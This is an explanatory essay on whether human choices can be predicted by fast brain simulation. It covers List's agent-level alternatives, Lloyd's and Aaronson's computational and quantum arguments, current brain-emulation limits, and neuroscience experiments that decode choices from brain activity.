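List's proposal can be read as a principled way to decide which variations count. He thinks the conditional and dispositional readings miss what we normally mean by the ability to do otherwise. In his view, doing otherwise has to be *possible*, not merely what would have happened if something else had been different, and we should judge what is possible for a person by our best theory of human action rather than by physics. Such a theory describes people by their beliefs, desires, intentions and surroundings.

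This description is coarser than the physical one. It depends on the physical facts, in that two people cannot differ psychologically unless something physical differs as well. But many physical states can realise the same psychological state, much as many arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. Suppose that there are two microstates, complete physical descriptions of a woman's brain and everything affecting it, and that her psychological state is the same in both:

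| Microstate | Psychological state | What the laws produce next |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | undecided between tea and coffee | she has tea |
| m2 | undecided between tea and coffee | she has coffee |

The physical level is deterministic, because each microstate has exactly one continuation. At the psychological level, one state has two continuations, and nothing in her beliefs, desires or surroundings settles which will follow. The two physical histories differ all the way back, but if they realise the same psychological history up to this moment, the future branches at her choice. List's formula is:

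*X was possible for S at time t* means *in some possible history with the same psychological past up to t, S does X*.

In *Free will, determinism, and chance*, List calls the view "compatibilist libertarianism". He agrees with libertarians that free will requires an open future at the level of agency, and with compatibilists that determinism in physics does not rule one out.

List relies on the sciences of human behaviour to argue that people actually have alternatives of this kind, since a consistent model alone does not show that they do. An economist who explains what consumers buy starts from the options they had, and adding or removing an option can change the prediction even if nobody chooses that option. List thinks we should accept as real whatever our best theories of a subject need, as we do with electrons, and that theories of human action need options.

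He finds support in the linguist Angelika Kratzer's work on "can". She holds that the word always carries an "in view of" phrase, often unspoken. You can fly from London to Paris in view of the transport available, but perhaps not in view of your bank balance. When a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, she does not mean in view of the entire situation, including everything that moved him to kill, so a philosopher who says no on those grounds is not answering the judge's question.

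List says he would give up the view if psychology itself became deterministic, so that a person's psychological state always left her only one possible action, because agent-level alternatives would then disappear. The level at which a simulation works therefore matters. A machine that copied the woman's neurons could predict tea every time without removing her alternatives in List's sense, because it would be using details that her psychological state leaves out. List thinks ordinary predictability is harmless too. But if a machine used only people's beliefs, desires and surroundings and its predictions were never wrong, that would be evidence that a person's psychological state does leave only one possible action.

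### Only one microstate was actual

One objection is that the woman's brain was in only one of the two microstates. If it was in m1, the laws determined that she would choose tea. Gebharter (2020) develops this objection in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* using a small probabilistic model. Applied to the choice of drink, the model has three microstates, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third both realise the undecided state, but the second leads to tea and the third to coffee. Given only that she is undecided, the probability of tea is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375, and the probability of coffee is 0.625. Both are above zero, so her future seems to branch.

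In a deterministic world, the past and the laws put the woman's brain in exactly one microstate. Gebharter argues that probabilities such as 0.3 and 0.5 can only represent somebody's ignorance of which one it is. If we assign the actual microstate a probability of 1 and the others 0, only one branch remains. The model may explain why the woman *feels* free, since she does not know her own microstate, but List set out to show that she *is* free.

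*Agential possibilities* (List 2023) contains an answer to this, although it does not mention Gebharter. List argues that the world is deterministic or indeterministic only relative to a level of description. Each level has its own notion of possibility, and one system can be deterministic at a lower level and indeterministic at a higher one. He writes that it would be a mistake to think that only the lower-level description is correct. On this view, bringing in the actual microstate changes the question from what was possible for the woman to what was physically possible for her particles.

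That reply keeps the view consistent, but it does not give incompatibilists what List seemed to offer them. Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, point out that List's definition makes coffee accessible to the woman even though every physical history in which she gets it is inaccessible. They call this result absurd, because she cannot have coffee without some physical state that amounts to having it. In their view, List can avoid it only by giving up the principle that the whole past is fixed. He can still hold the laws and her *psychological* past fixed. She could then have had coffee, because she has it in a world with the same laws and psychological history but different particles.

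The revised view is compatibilist, like Lewis's, but it keeps the laws, whereas Lewis allowed a small breach of them. It instead lets the microscopic past differ, while everything the woman ever thought or wanted stays the same. It comes closer than the other compatibilist readings to holding the agent's own history fixed, though it is not strict ability.

Agent-level openness also brings back the problem of luck. If the woman's psychological past is consistent with both drinks, it is hard to see how she controls which one she gets. List replies that an option can be possible for an agent without being rational for her. Luther, for example, could have recanted, but it would not have been rational for him. Alfred Mele objects that whether the woman takes the rational option then depends on the microstate, which she does not control. Sekatskaya and Gebharter answer part of this by separating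 kinds of control. On any theory of free will, nobody chooses which brain state realises her desire for tea, and her reasons can still explain the choice. But they think List's original version leaves her unable to make a causal difference to which future occurs.

Wright accepts that a higher level can be open while a lower one is deterministic, but objects to the view on other grounds. Economists can model choices without asking whether anyone deserves blame, so the options in their models may not be the alternatives that blame requires. Wright notes that Elzein and Pernu made similar criticisms in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock* (2017). They concluded that the approach does not break the deadlock between compatibilists and incompatibilists.

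### Deterministic software

List's paper on AI systems, forthcoming in the journal *Synthese*, shows what his criterion implies for things that are deterministic by design. List sets three conditions for free will, which he takes to be jointly sufficient as well as individually necessary:

- Intentional agency: the system acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
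- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not have acted as it did, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would have acted the same way.

We judge whether a system meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it in these terms. A computer's logic gates may allow only one next step, but they are the wrong level at which to look for alternatives, just as particles are in the case of the woman and her tea. If the best explanation of a program's behaviour treats it as an agent choosing among options, it has alternatives even though its algorithm is deterministic. The free will belongs to the whole system that the computer runs, not to the hardware.

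List attributes free will only where treating the system as a choice-making agent is clearly the better explanation. This excludes a simple chess computer. We can describe it as considering every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score, but we can describe it equally well with a fixed rule that gives exactly one next position for each position, without mentioning goals or options. A thermostat is excluded for the same reason. List concedes in a note that the second description of the chess computer may not be entirely independent of the first, because if we need the original scoring function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the choosing. The broad method can therefore imply that a simple chess program could have castled, even though by List's criterion it never had a choice to make.

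A faster simulation of the brain would test this criterion. List says that an AI system may qualify if it is so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals is practically infeasible. A machine that computed your decisions from your neurons would make it feasible to explain you without psychology, at least as far as prediction goes. Would you then be in the same position as the chess computer? List's earlier paper suggests not, since he holds there that higher-level phenomena do not go away when we learn how they emerge. A printout of neural states could show that you will have tea without showing why you prefer it to coffee, or what your brain has in common with those of other people who choose tea. But this answer depends on how good the psychological explanation is, regardless of whether an alternative is practically feasible. List needs to use that standard, rather than practical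 infeasibility, if people are to keep their free will once a working simulation exists.

List does not claim that any current AI system has free will, but Frank Martela argues in a 2025 paper that generative agents built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it, already have "functional free will". List reports that the paper draws on the same three conditions. Martela distinguishes functional from "physical free will". List rejects this distinction because it may suggest that the functional kind is a lesser substitute for the real thing, and because he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

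## Whether a brain can be simulated faster than it decides

Premise 2 of the fast-simulation argument is that a simulation can compute an agent's choice before the agent makes it. Some doubts about this are mathematical, because no program can predict what every other program will do. Others come from physics, which may prevent anyone from learning enough about a living brain to simulate it. A practical question is how close anyone has come to building such a simulation.

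Lloyd gave the mathematical doubt its best-known form. He calls anything that makes yes-or-no decisions a "decider" and models it as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows fixed rules one step at a time and never runs out of memory. Such a machine could in principle simulate the known laws of physics, so he takes his results to cover a dog deciding whether to fight or flee as well as software. A decider receives the description of a problem and either answers yes or no or computes forever. Since every decider has a finite set of rules, we can number all the deciders, and we can number the problems too.

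### Reversing the diagonal

Suppose that someone has written a predictor, a program that takes the number of any decider and the number of any problem and outputs the decider's answer. For the first three deciders and problems, its output might be:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

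The answers on the diagonal are yes, no, yes. If we reverse each one, we get no, yes, no. This sequence differs from the first row at problem 1, the second at problem 2 and the third at problem 3, so it matches no row of the table. The same is true however far we extend the table.

But anyone who has the predictor can build a decider that gives the reversed answers. When it receives problem k, it runs the predictor to find how decider k answers problem k, then gives the opposite answer. This decider is also a program, so it must have its own row, say row 5,000. On problem 5,000 it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so the predictor cannot exist.

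Lloyd's first theorem is about deciders with unlimited time. Here the predictor must also report when a decider will never reach an answer. The contrary decider can answer yes when the predictor reports this about it, which produces the same contradiction as before. The argument adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Lloyd concludes that no general method can determine whether a decider will reach a decision, let alone which one. Any given method must fail some fraction of the time, although better methods can fail less and less often.

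Real decisions have deadlines. A dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point, for example, must fight. Lloyd's second theorem therefore counts a failure to answer within T steps as a no, where T may be larger for longer problems and more complicated deciders. A general method can then predict any decision by running the decider for T steps. The remaining question is how long a general method must take.

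Lloyd answers this question with an argument that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. If a predictor always finished within T steps, a decider built to do the opposite of what it predicts could also finish within T steps, since reversing the prediction is all the decider adds. The table of answers that deciders give within T steps would then include a row for this decider, and its answer there would have to be the opposite of itself. So any general method for determining what deciders do within T steps must sometimes take more than T steps. The same reasoning applies to a decider who tries to work out her own future decisions, and Lloyd says it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

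### One brain and a faster machine

Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all deciders, but the fast-simulation argument needs only a method that works for one person. Suppose Bob has until Friday to accept or refuse a job. One of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the right answer, and it finishes almost at once. We may not know which one it is, but a theorem about all possible deciders cannot show that nobody could find out. Also, the decider that defeats the predictor does so by consulting it and then doing the opposite of what it predicts, which Bob is usually not doing.

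The theorems also measure computation in steps rather than seconds. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that about T² steps are enough to compute the contrary decider's answers. If T is a million, that is a trillion steps, and a machine that performs steps more than a million times as fast as the decider would still finish first. The extra work can be far smaller. Aaronson notes that one program can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the length of the input, in only n^2.0001 steps. For an input of a million bits, ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.14 per cent more steps.

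Aaronson puts little weight on computational obstacles, because Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. Bob may be unable to predict himself, but Aaronson thinks a prediction by Alice would threaten Bob's freedom more than one he made himself.

Lloyd's results do not support his claim that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider, or his claim elsewhere that this is true "on average". A general method has to exceed T steps for some decisions, but it may be quick for all the others. If a manager listens to arguments for an hour before refusing each request for money, a colleague who has noticed this can predict the refusal in a moment. Lloyd's wife put far less effort into predicting his lunch than he put into studying the menu. He also accepts that a neuroscientist who monitored a person's neural signals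 might accurately predict her decision before she knew it herself. His results do support the weaker claim that deciders cannot in general know their own decisions without deliberating.

### Systems with no shortcut

Astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet without tracking its molecules. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems do not allow such shortcuts, and that the only way to learn what they will do is to work through every step. He called this property computational irreducibility.

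His examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that change together by a fixed rule. The best-known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell stays alive only if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive only if exactly three are.

In Conway's Game of Life, a row of three live cells alternates between a row and a column. We know it will be a row after a million steps because a million is even. But other starting patterns develop in such complicated ways that computing all the earlier states seems to be the quickest way to find the millionth. According to Aaronson, Conway was certain that living beings would arise on a large enough board, fight over territory and write PhD theses.

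Wolfram strongly suspected that human behaviour is irreducible too, and that this explains "the apparent freedom of human will", but this remains unproven. Krumm and Müller report a formal definition by Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye, under which a function f is irreducible if every efficient way of computing f(n) essentially has to compute f(1) to f(n − 1) as well. They add that it is unclear how many functions satisfy this definition.

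Premise 2 may be true even if the brain is irreducible. The computer in Lloyd's scenario goes through the same steps as the brain at a higher speed, so it does not need a shortcut. If two computers run the same Game of Life pattern, the faster one reaches the millionth step first.

Selmer Bringsjord had a different objection. He called Wolfram's explanation "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong", because a will that appears free may not be free. If people are hard to predict, that may explain why they seem free to themselves and others, but it gives us no reason to think that they are. (Krumm and Müller try to go further by asking whether every successful prediction must reproduce the agent's own thinking, however long it takes.)

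### From uncomputable to free

*Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) tries to derive actual freedom from the diagonal argument. It describes an agent who falsifies every prediction about herself, and proves that no algorithm can predict all agents if some of them are like her. It concludes that free will is an uncomputable process that no computer can simulate, and that it belongs to an "extra-physical" part of the agent.

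The agent in their proof, however, is a computer program. It runs the predictor on itself and reverses the output, and if the predictor never finishes, neither does the program. An ordinary computer could run it step by step, so the proof gives no reason to think that any particular agent does something a computer cannot do. Nayakar and Srikanth base the extra-physical part on a separate argument that libertarian free will, if it exists, must interfere with physical laws. They also describe a saint whose will is so free that he always chooses the good. They call him free although he is perfectly predictable, so even on their account freedom does not require unpredictability.

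In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) argues that some questions about the future of any truly autonomous system are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question of that kind correctly. For the proof, Azadi assumes an agent that can pursue arbitrary goals and use its environment as the unlimited memory of a Turing machine. Deciding whether such an agent will ever reach a goal is then as hard as the halting problem.

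People have finite brains and limited time. One of Azadi's own lemmas relies on the fact that it is decidable whether a machine with bounded memory will stop, because such a machine has only finitely many possible states. The result also applies only to questions with no time limit. There may be no general way to determine whether an idealised, immortal Jane will ever confess, but one can find out whether she confesses by noon by running the simulation up to that point.

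### Lloyd's test for believing oneself free

Lloyd's theorems are more useful for explaining why people believe they are free, which was his main purpose. He turned them into a test that deciders give themselves:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by recursive reasoning, that is, by any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
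4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that she has free will. Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying.

A thermostat is a decider, since it takes in the temperature and turns the furnace on or off, but it has only two internal states and cannot model itself. The operating system of a computer or phone is more capable. It determines which programs run, allocates memory to them and to itself, and could simulate other computers. In an interview Lloyd imagines, an operating system says that it cannot know its decisions beforehand because it has to run its algorithms to work them out. He concludes that it seems to meet all the criteria for free will and behaves as if it had free will, although it need not be conscious.

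That conclusion goes beyond the test, which only concerns whether a system is likely to *believe* that it is free. Even the belief does not follow from the theorems. An operating system that cannot predict its own decisions may have no beliefs about its will, and Lloyd accepts that a trivial device could be wired to output "yes, yes, yes, no". Passing the test also has no bearing on premise 2, since someone with a faster machine may still be able to predict a decision that the decider herself cannot.

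### Reading a brain without destroying it

Even with a fast computer, Alice can't predict Bob's choices unless she can find out what state his brain is in, and Aaronson thinks the serious obstacles are in this step. He allows her any physically possible technology that leaves Bob unharmed, even swarms of tiny robots that record every synapse, so only a law of physics could make the step impossible.

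Aaronson's candidate is the no-cloning theorem, according to which no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the chances of getting 0 or 1 when someone measures it. Suppose that a machine copies |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so when the machine receives α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ it has to produce

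α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two genuine copies would instead be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two results can agree only if α or β is zero. Measuring the qubit first does not help, because a measurement yields a single bit and the rest of the information is lost.

Whether this protects Bob depends on how brains work. Aaronson, who does not think the brain is a quantum computer, asks whether it has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of features that encode everything relevant to memory and thought and are each large enough to measure without harm. Microscopic events would affect this layer only as random noise with known probabilities. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a layer. If it does, a scanner could copy the layer and ignore the rest. If it does not, any scan will miss or disturb something that matters to Bob's decisions.

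Microscopic events might matter because brains can amplify them. Whether a neuron fires depends on channels that let sodium ions through, and in the standard equations these channels open and close at random. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told the philosopher Mark Balaguer that we do not know how much of this randomness comes from quantum events and how much from thermal motion. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for neuroscience, describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex with 3.5 million neurons. If a single spike (one neuron's brief electrical pulse) is changed in the model, the effects spread through the network almost as fast as the physical delays allow.

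A disturbance that spreads quickly may still leave a decision unchanged. If Bob loves coffee and detests tea, one extra spike is unlikely to make him order tea. A simulation that left out the microscopic details could predict choices like this one, and premise 2 would be true of them. The physical limits matter most for closely balanced choices.

### Freebits and the fixed past

Aaronson would not count amplified quantum events as a source of freedom if they were merely random, because a machine that gave their exact probabilities would still be a complete predictor in his sense. He looks instead for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which people have no agreed way to express as a probability. For example, people don't agree on the chance that humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years, whereas almost everyone can agree on the chance that the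 last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now.

Aaronson suggests that the universe's initial quantum state may be a physical source of such uncertainty. No known law determines that state or gives probabilities for it. Most quantum states around us arose later, from sources a predictor could examine, such as the laser that emitted a photon. But some qubits may have reached us from the early universe without any large-scale object in between that would reveal their state. Aaronson calls these "freebits". If the brain amplified a freebit enough to change a decision, nobody could have predicted that decision or even its probability. He considers the faint radiation left over from the early universe as a possible carrier, but points out that it was emitted about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and that someone deep in a mine would be shielded from it.

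He says that he remains sceptical of the freebit picture himself, and lists several discoveries that would refute it:

- Scientists learn to predict people as accurately as comets.
- Quantum events take far too long to affect what neurons do. Ten seconds would be acceptable, but a year would not.
- The same quantum events leave other large-scale traces, which a predictor could measure without touching the brain.
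- Every quantum state that matters to a decision turns out to have a large-scale origin, like the photon from the laser.

A simple description of the universe's initial state would also threaten the picture, by removing the source of the uncertainty.

The objection to freebits that Aaronson considers most serious involves a deterministic AI program that converses as well as a person and breaks ties between equally good options using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If the gerbil's movements are subject to Knightian uncertainty, the combined system seems to have the freedom Aaronson describes, and unplugging the gerbil would take it away. That is hard to believe, since the gerbil contributes nothing to the program's reasoning. Aaronson replies that replacing the gerbil with another source of noise would leave the program the same, while it may be impossible to separate a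 brain's noise from its thinking. This would explain why a brain is harder to copy than a program, but not how an unpredictable disturbance gives a person control over what she does. Aaronson claims only that such unpredictability is necessary for free will, not sufficient.

The picture also lets Aaronson answer the consequence argument, which assumes that nobody has a choice about the remote past. He accepts this for what he calls macrofacts, which someone could in principle have learned without disturbing anything, such as whether a Stegosaurus kicked a certain rock. He denies it for some microfacts, such as the polarisation of a particular photon. Many microscopic pasts are compatible with the same large-scale history, and our choices today might help select one of them. He calls this a form of "multiple-pasts compatibilism", a term he takes from John Martin Fischer.

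Aaronson uses two rules to let a choice help determine the past without the paradoxes of time travel, in which someone prevents the causes of her own action. Present events can cause past microfacts but never past macrofacts, and a microfact with a cause in its future does not cause anything else.

The revised version of List's view also allowed the microscopic past to be different, but Aaronson's version depends on what a predictor could find out. If Alice had a machine that could measure everything relevant to Bob's choice in advance without disturbing it, the facts it measured would be macrofacts, and on Aaronson's view Bob would have no control over them. Bob could then no longer use this answer to the consequence argument.

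### What brain simulations can do in late 2026

No one can yet simulate a particular person's brain at any speed. Some simulations run faster than the tissue they represent, but they are small and generic. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, at a record 22.7 times real speed. Adding hardware does not always help, since using eight processors instead of four reduced the speed to at most 15.6 times real speed.

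The circuit's connections are random, with overall statistics based on data from rats and cats, so it does not represent any individual's brain. According to Helmholtz's *Faster than the Biological Model* (2022), an interview with the researcher Arne Heittmann, a circuit of about this size is roughly one millionth of a human brain and cannot learn.

Larger models run more slowly. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated parts of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex. The simulation had 4.1 million neurons and ran about 15 times slower than real time. They also ran a random network of about 230 million neurons on 1,024 graphics processors. They estimate that the supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. To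 model a particular person, such a network would also need data on that person's connections and the properties of their neurons.

Those data are much further off than the computing power. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that nobody had recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, not even a worm's. The largest volume of human brain mapped down to the synapses was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. They make such a map by preserving a person's brain after death and cutting it into very thin slices, so it could not be ready in time to predict any of that person's decisions. Zanichelli and colleagues expect comprehensive recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely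 difficult for the foreseeable future. Models of worms and flies, however, have reproduced some simple behaviours and predicted how certain circuits respond.

Prediction may not require a copy of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a system's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match its outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate her style convincingly, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out.

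Some neuroscientists now train large AI models to predict brain responses directly from recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that the field is divided over whether such models will help explain how brains work. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. The recordings will include people making decisions, according to Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026), a Slovenian news report. Premise 2 requires only a correct prediction before the choice, so such a model could satisfy it without explaining how the brain reached its decision.

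## How well choices have been predicted in experiments

Neuroscientists have predicted some choices from brain recordings, without simulating the brain. They record a person's brain activity before many choices, note what the person did each time, and train a program called a classifier to distinguish the patterns that preceded one action from those that preceded another. How impressive the predictions are depends on how accurate the classifier is compared with guessing, how far ahead it can predict, and exactly what it predicts.

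These experiments grew out of a 1983 study by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, which did not predict any choices. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked while watching a clock whose hand went round about every two seconds, and then to report where the clock hand had been when they decided to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. According to *The Volitional (In)significance of Neuroscience* (Lam, 2016), the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the reported decision came about 200 milliseconds before it. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person is conscious of deciding. But the build-up appeared only when Libet averaged blocks of 40 movements, so nobody watching the recording could have predicted when the next movement would come. The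 reported times may also be too late, because people may take a moment to notice that they have decided.

### Left or right, now or later

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) used brain imaging to predict which of two buttons people would press. Participants lay in a scanner that tracks changes in blood flow and pressed a button with the left or right hand whenever they felt like it. Patterns of activity in the frontal and parietal cortex carried information about the choice up to ten seconds before people were aware of having made it. According to the British magazine *The Psychologist*, activity in another region predicted when they would move, up to five seconds ahead.

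Predictions of left or right ten seconds ahead were correct only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Measured in bits, a forecast with 60 per cent accuracy removes only about 3 per cent of the uncertainty about a choice between two equally likely options. Lam points out that the early activity may only have biased the decision, although better scanners and algorithms might also improve the accuracy. The team made the predictions by analysing the scans after the experiment was over. In a press release carried by the German science news service idw, the researchers said they did not yet know whether a decision prepared by this early activity could still be reversed.

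Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, used much more precise recordings. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the brains of twelve patients with epilepsy to find where their seizures began, and the electrodes also recorded the activity of 1,019 neurons. The patients pressed a key whenever they felt the urge and used a clock like Libet's to report when they had felt it. On average, the reported time was 193 milliseconds before the key press. From the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a region that helps to plan movements, a classifier detected the coming decision with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the reported time.

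The classifier had to distinguish activity shortly before a decision from activity a second or two earlier, so guessing would again have been right half the time. It did not have to predict what the patients would do, because most of them could only press one key with one finger. A few patients could choose which hand to use, and their choice could be predicted from their neurons better than chance. Fried and colleagues pooled the 256 neurons from different patients as though they had recorded them together. With 37 neurons recorded simultaneously in a single session, accuracy was 73 per cent half a second before the reported decision.

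The program also estimated when each decision was made. It missed 2 per cent of the decisions and placed the rest an average of 152 milliseconds before the time the patient reported. But the standard deviation was 370 milliseconds, so many of the estimates fell after the reported time.

### An opponent with an earphone

All of these predictions came too late to use. In 2012, Maoz, Ye and colleagues built a system that could predict a choice while the person was still waiting to act, and they let an opponent profit from its predictions (*Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset*).

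The participants were again epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Each played matching pennies, a version of rock paper scissors with two options. After a five-second countdown, patient and opponent each raised a hand. The patient won ten cents from the opponent if they raised different hands and lost ten cents if they raised the same one. This gave patients a small financial reason to be unpredictable.

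In the real-time games, the opponent was an experimenter wearing earphones. Half a second before the signal to move, the computer predicted which hand the patient would choose and played a tone in the experimenter's left or right ear to indicate which hand would win. An arrow on a screen behind the patient indicated the same hand. The system had learned from brain activity in earlier rounds and had no access to the patient's record of left and right choices.

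The system predicted correctly 72 per cent of the time for one patient and 63 per cent for another. An opponent who followed the predictions for the first patient would win 36 rounds out of 50 and make $2.20, whereas one who guessed would break even on average. When Maoz and colleagues replayed the recordings of seven patients through a version of the system that could track more signals, accuracy close to the signal to move rose to 83 per cent. It reached 92 per cent when the system made no prediction for the 30 per cent of rounds in which its confidence was lowest. More than four seconds before the signal to move, accuracy was about 65 per cent.

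This is closer to Lloyd's imagined computer than anything Libet did, because the prediction came before the action and somebody acted on it. But it may not have come before the choice. The patients had five seconds to think and could not move until the countdown ended, so some of them had probably settled on a hand before the tone sounded. In those rounds, the computer detected a decision the patient had already made. The experimenters did not ask the patients when they decided, so nobody knows how often this happened.

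The researchers also excluded two games because one patient kept raising the right hand, whether it won or lost. Someone could have predicted most of those moves from the patient's earlier ones, without recording brain activity.

### Trying to beat the computer

In *Decoding and predicting intentions*, John-Dylan Haynes (2011) called for experiments that would give people real-time predictions of their decisions, to find out whether they could still reverse those decisions. Schultze-Kraft (2016) describes such an experiment in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*. He carried it out with Haynes and others, and they called it a duel between a person and a machine.

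Each participant sat with one foot next to a pedal. A light turned green, and after two seconds they could press the pedal whenever they wanted, but they had to keep still if the light turned red. They earned a bonus for pressing before the light turned red and for waiting longer to press.

In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used scalp recordings from this stage to train a classifier for each person to distinguish the 1.2 seconds before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before a round began. They dropped two of the twelve participants, whose readiness potentials were so weak that the classifier did little better than chance. In the second stage, the program checked the recording every ten milliseconds and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. The participants did not know about this change. Before the third stage, the researchers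 told them that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable.

| How the round ended | Stage 1: random red light | Stage 2: predictor, participants unaware | Stage 3: predictor, participants told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite a red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move after a red light but stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
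| Red light and no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

People won about two-thirds of the rounds against the random light and less than a third against the classifier. Knowing about the classifier did not help them, and their readiness potentials kept the same shape when they tried to be unpredictable. In the third stage, nine of the ten said they felt predicted.

But the program's predictions came very late. In most of the rounds where someone pressed despite a red light, the light changed after their leg muscles became active. If it changed less than 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active, people started to move but could often stop before they pressed the pedal. If it changed earlier, they hardly ever moved.

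To check whether the program ever detected a movement that early, the researchers had left the light green in 40 per cent of the rounds in the last two stages and recorded the prediction without showing it. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active. This suggests that when the light did turn red that early, people were cancelling movements that their brains had begun to prepare.

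Some of the rounds with a red light and no movement were surely false alarms, but others were probably real cancellations, because another brain signal that accompanies the preparation of movement was often present. A classifier trained on that signal detected it in these rounds with 58.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.5 per cent when the light had changed at random.

Schultze-Kraft concludes that there is a point of no return about 200 milliseconds before a movement begins. He attributes it to the time a person needs to react to a stop signal, which is also about 200 milliseconds. Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett used a different method and put the point at 130 milliseconds, according to *Probing for Intentions*. The review *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* adds that the point probably varies from one movement to the next and may be impossible to identify on a single occasion.

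The duel showed that, at least for simple movements, early activity that usually leads to a movement does not make it inevitable, a question Soon's team had left open. People can still stop if they get a reason to. The computer's task was also fairly narrow. *Free Will and Neuroscience* notes that it predicted whether and when people would move, but not which of several things they would do.

### Noise that crosses a threshold

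Why does the readiness potential begin so early if the movement can still be cancelled much later? Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, proposed that its early part is not a sign of a decision at all. In their model, a level of activity x changes in small steps of time Δt:

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The leak k pulls the activity x back down, more strongly when x is higher. In the last term, ξ is a fresh random number at each step and c sets the size of the noise. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. Without noise, x would settle at I/k. When that level is just below the threshold, x can cross only with an upward fluctuation, so the noise largely determines when the person moves.

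According to the model, the slow build-up results from averaging. Suppose a river rises and falls with the weather and occasionally floods. If we line up the records of a hundred floods by the moment the water overflowed, the average level will climb steadily for days beforehand. The river rose just as much on many other occasions and then fell again, but the average leaves those out. Similarly, researchers who line up brain recordings by the moment of movement select the fluctuations that happened to reach the threshold.

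Schurger and colleagues tested this by interrupting people at unpredictable moments and asking them to respond at once. If activity constantly drifts up and down, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. As the model predicted, a slow change in voltage like the readiness potential came before the fast responses. The change began well before the interruption, when people could not have been preparing to respond to it.

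On this interpretation, the brain commits to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, which Schultze-Kraft puts at around 200 milliseconds before the movement. This is close to when Libet's participants said they had decided. A program that detects rising activity a second ahead can indicate that a movement is more likely than usual, but it can't predict the exact moment because the fluctuations that will determine it have not happened yet.

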